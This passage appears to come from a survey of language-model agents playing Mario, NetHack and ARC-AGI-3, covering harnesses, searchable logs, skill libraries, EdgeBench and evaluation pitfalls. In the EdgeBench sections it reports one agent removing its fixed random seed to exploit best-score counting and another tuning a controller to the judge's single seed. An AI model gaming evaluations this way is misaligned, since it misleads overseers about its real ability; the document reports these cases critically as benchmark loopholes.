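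Two later benchmarks, *lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) and *Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), remove this problem by advancing the game only after the model returns an action. Both score the model by how far Mario gets, not by whether he finishes.

Pausing the game while a language model chooses its move is reasonable for testing whether the model can judge a jump, but it removes the time limit that shaped the early Mario contests. The distance a model covers in a paused game is therefore no evidence of how it would have placed in those contests.

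### PRO-LONG: a log the model can search

A NetHack game can last more than 10,000 actions, far more than a model can usefully keep in its context. Many harnesses ask the model to write summaries, but a summary may leave out a detail that matters only later. PRO-LONG, a harness by Fox and colleagues, instead logs every observation, action and outcome, and the model searches the log for what it needs. The model is a coding agent, meaning a language model that can open files and run programs. To find where it last saw a staircase, for example, it can search the log for the staircase symbol or write a short Python script to do so. Fox and colleagues call this *programmatic memory*.

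In NetHack, the agent can take up to 20,000 actions per game and submit up to 30 at a time. The harness stops a batch early if the hero takes damage or changes level, a new monster appears, or one action takes several game turns. This keeps the agent from walking on while a monster attacks it. People still supply some of the knowledge, as they did for the agents of 2021, because the instructions include advice such as eating before the hero is weak with hunger and not digging near hostile monsters.

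In one example from the study, a troll stood next to a hero with 11 of 40 health points left. The agent zapped the troll with a wand of polymorph, which turns a monster into a different one. Most creatures are less dangerous than a troll, so this was a sensible gamble.

Fox and colleagues grouped the games into *lifetimes*, in which the same agent played five games in a row from the same random seed. PRO-LONG kept its log from one game to the next. The comparison agent had the same model and tools but no log, although it could save its own notes. The table shows the progress of the best game in each lifetime, averaged over 10 lifetimes per version for GPT-5.6 and 15 for Kimi K3.

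| Model | Without the log | With the log | Best single game with the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 13.5% | 24.5% | 40.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.1% | 11.3% | 37.9% |

The log helped only modestly in the first game of a lifetime, when there was no earlier game to consult, but its advantage grew over the later games. Several lifetimes with the log began with one or two games below 5% and then reached 20% to 40%, while those without it mostly stayed low. This is good evidence that the agents used what they had recorded.

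### Why the best of five is not reliability

Like the best-of-ten win rates in Mario, a best-of-five score can make an agent look better than its typical game. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of reaching 25% progress in any game and otherwise reaches 2%. Its average is 6.6%. The chance that at least one of five games goes well is $1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$, so the expected best score is

$$0.67 \times 25\% + 0.33 \times 2\% \approx 17.5\%$$

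That is more than two and a half times the average, with no improvement in play. The comparison in the table is still fair, because the agents without the log also had five attempts. But a reader can't use the 24.5% to predict the score in the next game. A lifetime with scores of 2%, 2%, 2%, 2% and 25% gets the same mark as one with five scores of 25%.

Every game in a lifetime starts from the same seed, which further limits the result. The log can contain facts about that one dungeon as well as lessons about NetHack. The 2010 Mario learning track had the same ambiguity. To separate the two kinds of learning, researchers could give an agent its log from five games and then test it once in each of many new dungeons.

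Even the best game, at 40.8%, was not a win, which would have counted as 100%.

### How much of the score belongs to the harness?

The harness can matter as much as a new generation of model. The clearest case is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. On the same day, the model scored 99.9% on a harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

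These percentages reflect both how many levels an agent completes and how few actions it takes. For each completed level, the benchmark awards roughly $(h/a)^2$, where $a$ is the number of actions the agent took and $h$ is the number a fairly good human player took. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level. A better harness can therefore raise the score by helping the agent complete more levels or use fewer actions.

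Fox and colleagues studied which part of a harness improves performance. They ran GPT-5.5 on the 25 public games, with at most 500 actions per game, and gave it more and more ways to use the log.

| Tools available | Average score |
|---|---|
| Reading files | 23.1% |
| Also searching for text patterns | 27.2% |
| Also running Python | 38.3% |
| Also writing and editing files | 41.2% |

An agent with all these tools but no log scored 24.0%. Python and the log therefore each added little alone, and most of the gain came from combining them. A larger working context didn't help. When the researchers cut the context to about a quarter of its size, the agent with the log did as well as before, while the one without it got worse.

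A harness can get credit for gains that come from extra attempts. Some developers now have a language model revise its own harness over several rounds and report the improved score. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that each round is also another try at the tasks, and that developers often tune and test the harness on the same ones. They compared this method with simpler ones on a set of programming tasks, using the same budget for each. Without access to the tests that check the answers, three models solved an average of 68.2% of the tasks with the original harness, 67.4% with the evolved one, and 72.3% when they made five attempts and chose the best one themselves.

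Long games were an exception. Under equal budgets, revising the harness for each task beat repeated attempts with a fixed harness by 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and by 11% on a group of games from EdgeBench, a benchmark that also includes NetHack. Wang and colleagues think this is because games leave room for improvement, follow unfamiliar rules and give detailed feedback. Measuring how much the harness helps in games requires an equal-budget comparison.

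### Skills written by people, chosen by a model

*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* examines the effect of changing the actions a model can take, whereas PRO-LONG changes what it remembers. The paper introduces CodeHack, a library of Python routines for NetHack, 78 of which are available in the game. Each routine, or *skill*, handles a job such as exploring a level, fighting at close range, picking up armour or leaving a shop. The language model picks a skill, and the code enters the keystrokes to carry it out.

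If the model chooses "explore", for example, the routine may walk through several rooms, using a stored map of everything seen so far. After every keypress, a separate check interrupts the routine and returns control to the model if the hero has lost health or a hostile monster has come within reach.

The researchers tested 14 language models without further training. The models played with single game commands, with skills, or with both.

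| Average over 14 models | Single commands | Both | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.69% | 1.88% | 1.98% |
| Game score | 84 | 291 | 318 |
| Deepest dungeon level | 1.19 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
| Cost per game | $4.35 | $1.36 | $0.59 |

Skills nearly tripled progress and cut the cost by 86%, mainly because the model made only about a fifth as many decisions. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, reached level 4 in 84% of its games with skills and in 3% without them. All three versions had the same stored map and the same interruptions, so the difference must come from the actions available to the model.

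Average progress was still only about 2%. In small test worlds built from NetHack's parts, the skills raised GPT-5's success rate by an average of 55 percentage points. The rate rose from 28% to 97% on a task that involves finding a wand and killing a minotaur with it, and from zero to 25% on the hardest task, which combines a maze, a river of lava and a minotaur.

A fixed skill library will always have gaps. In one game, GPT-5's hero was inside a closed vault, and CodeHack has no rule for getting out, although AutoAscend does. GPT-5 tried several skills without success, then used single commands to drop the hero's gold, as the guard demanded, and walk out. It then went back to exploring with a skill. When the researchers removed whole groups of skills, models that could still use single commands generally lost less performance than models restricted to skills. Giving models both options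 more than doubled the cost of a game compared with skills alone.

The skills also made training more effective. The researchers trained two small models with PPO, using the change in game score as the reward. Training raised their average depth from about 1.1 to 1.5 levels with single commands and from about 2.5 to 5.2 with skills. The skills probably helped because a randomly chosen skill often does something useful, such as finding a staircase, while random keypresses rarely do. First training the small models to imitate a larger one, Gemma-4-31B, raised the average to 5.7.

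### Twelve hours to write a NetHack player

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also gives language models the job of writing the routines, which people did in CodeHack. It consists of 134 long tasks from ByteDance. In one of them, a model has 12 hours to write a program that plays NetHack. The program chooses the moves in the test games, so the model acts as the programmer, much as the AutoAscend team did in 2021.

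The model edits and tries out its program in one isolated environment. When it submits a version, a second environment runs the program on hidden tests and returns a score, which the model can use to revise the program and submit again. A run's result is its best score so far. Each model had three runs, and the benchmark converts the results to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | NetHack task, average of three runs | Standard deviation |
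|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 41.9 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22.5 | 4.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.6 | 16.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.4 | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.3 | 2.3 |

Opus 4.8 is well ahead in NetHack, but the next three models' runs varied too much for their order to mean much. On a similar task in Dungeon Crawl Stone Soup, however, GPT-5.5 scored 13.4 and Opus 8.3. The harnesses also differed, with Opus running mainly with a context of a million tokens (the units of text a model processes) and the other models with about a quarter as much or less. In a separate test on 42 tasks, the larger context raised Opus's score by 4.4 points after 12 hours. A similar effect in NetHack would be too small to explain its lead.

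A model with so much time and so many submissions can improve its score by luck. To test this, Zhu and colleagues ran Opus on 17 tasks and compared one continuous 12-hour run with the best of six separate two-hour runs. The continuous run averaged 43.0 and the best of six averaged 36.1, so building on earlier work was better on average than starting over.

While the researchers were still developing the benchmark, one agent exploited luck in the NetHack task by removing the fixed random seed from its program. Its scores then varied more from one submission to the next, and only the best one counted. Over 311 submissions, its average score was 484 and its best was 1,501.

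*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) classifies this case, which resembles the false Oracle in NetHack, as a loophole in the evaluation. Zhu and colleagues revised or excluded the tasks affected by such problems. Their remedies included limiting submissions and using hidden seeds for games that involve chance.

### Forward models written by a language model

Baumgarten had to build the simulator for his Mario planner himself. A language model can now write a simulator from a description of the rules or from observation, and a search algorithm can use it to choose moves.

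Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) did this for board and card games in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*. A language model read the rules and some sample games, then wrote Python functions that return the legal moves, the next state and whether the game is over. Monte Carlo tree search used these functions to look ahead. For games with hidden cards, the model also wrote a function that estimates what the player can't see. In nine of ten games, the resulting agent matched or beat the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly. The researchers had invented four of the games, so the agent could not have succeeded at those by remembering strategies.

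A model playing ARC-AGI-3 has to infer the rules. Fox and colleagues describe two harnesses, WorldModeler and Schema, that instruct the model to write a simulator and keep correcting it. In Schema, the model writes a function that takes the current grid and an action and predicts the next grid. A tool compares the predictions with the actual results, and a breadth-first search then looks for a winning sequence of actions.

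PRO-LONG doesn't require a simulator, but its agents sometimes wrote one. In one game, the player moves two blocks through a maze at the same time. GPT-5.5 wrote code for how the blocks move and searched over their combined positions, finding routes of more than 50 actions. The model scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% without the log.

These games are small and, once the player understands them, largely predictable. NetHack is neither, and none of these agents wrote a simulator of the whole game. PRO-LONG's instructions for NetHack suggest breadth-first search only for spatial puzzles such as finding a route.

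### Comparing these agents with AutoAscend

None of the published figures can be compared directly with AutoAscend's. Its median of about 5,300 points comes from games with random roles that often lasted more than 27,000 steps. The CodeHack agents always played a Valkyrie, one of the strongest roles, in games capped at 5,000 steps, a limit that more than half of AutoAscend's games would have reached. PRO-LONG's results use BALROG's progress measure and repeated seeds, and EdgeBench uses its own scale.

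A proper comparison would take little work, because AutoAscend's code is public. Researchers could run it with the same roles, seeds and step limit as a language model, then calculate its progress from the levels it reached. They would still need to interpret the result carefully, since AutoAscend plays for points rather than depth.

### What counts as symbolic now?

The 2021 NetHack Challenge classed an agent as neural if it made substantial use of a neural network. This definition worked when people wrote all the rules that symbolic agents followed. Language models can also write such rules, so it now matters whether the network is used before the game or during it.

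| Agent | Who wrote the code | What decides during play |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAscend | People | Code |
| RAPH | People | Code, with a network for fights |
| Language model with CodeHack | People | A network picks the skill, and code carries it out |
| PRO-LONG | People wrote the harness, and the model adds its own tools | A network, sometimes helped by a search it wrote |
| EdgeBench program | A language model | The submitted code |

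In CodeHack, a network decides when to fight and code does the fighting, which reverses RAPH's division of labour. An EdgeBench program that contains no trained network is a symbolic agent while it plays, even though a language model wrote it. If AutoAscend won because its developers could quickly turn knowledge into code, a language model that programs well has the same advantage.

People can read and test such code in ways they can't with a network's weights. They can run a single CodeHack skill in a small test world, and the library's developers found and fixed many faults this way. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, PRO-LONG's agent itself checked its simulator with a script that replayed every recorded action and compared the predicted boards with the real ones.

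Passing such a check shows only that the simulator fits what the agent has already seen. In the maze with two blocks, the agent had to add a variable for a switch when later levels introduced one. Until then, its simulator could match every record and still be wrong about the next level. Code can also overfit a test. In an EdgeBench task with a simulated walking robot, one agent tuned its controller to the one seed the judge used at the time. The controller scored 301.5 on that seed and averaged about 12 over 100 other runs.

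The code doesn't explain every decision either. Anyone can see what "explore" does in CodeHack, but the language model makes the choice to explore when the hero should have prayed. Testing that choice means playing many games. At the average prices in the CodeHack study, the 4,096 games that each finalist program played in 2021 would cost about $2,400 with skills and $17,800 with single commands.
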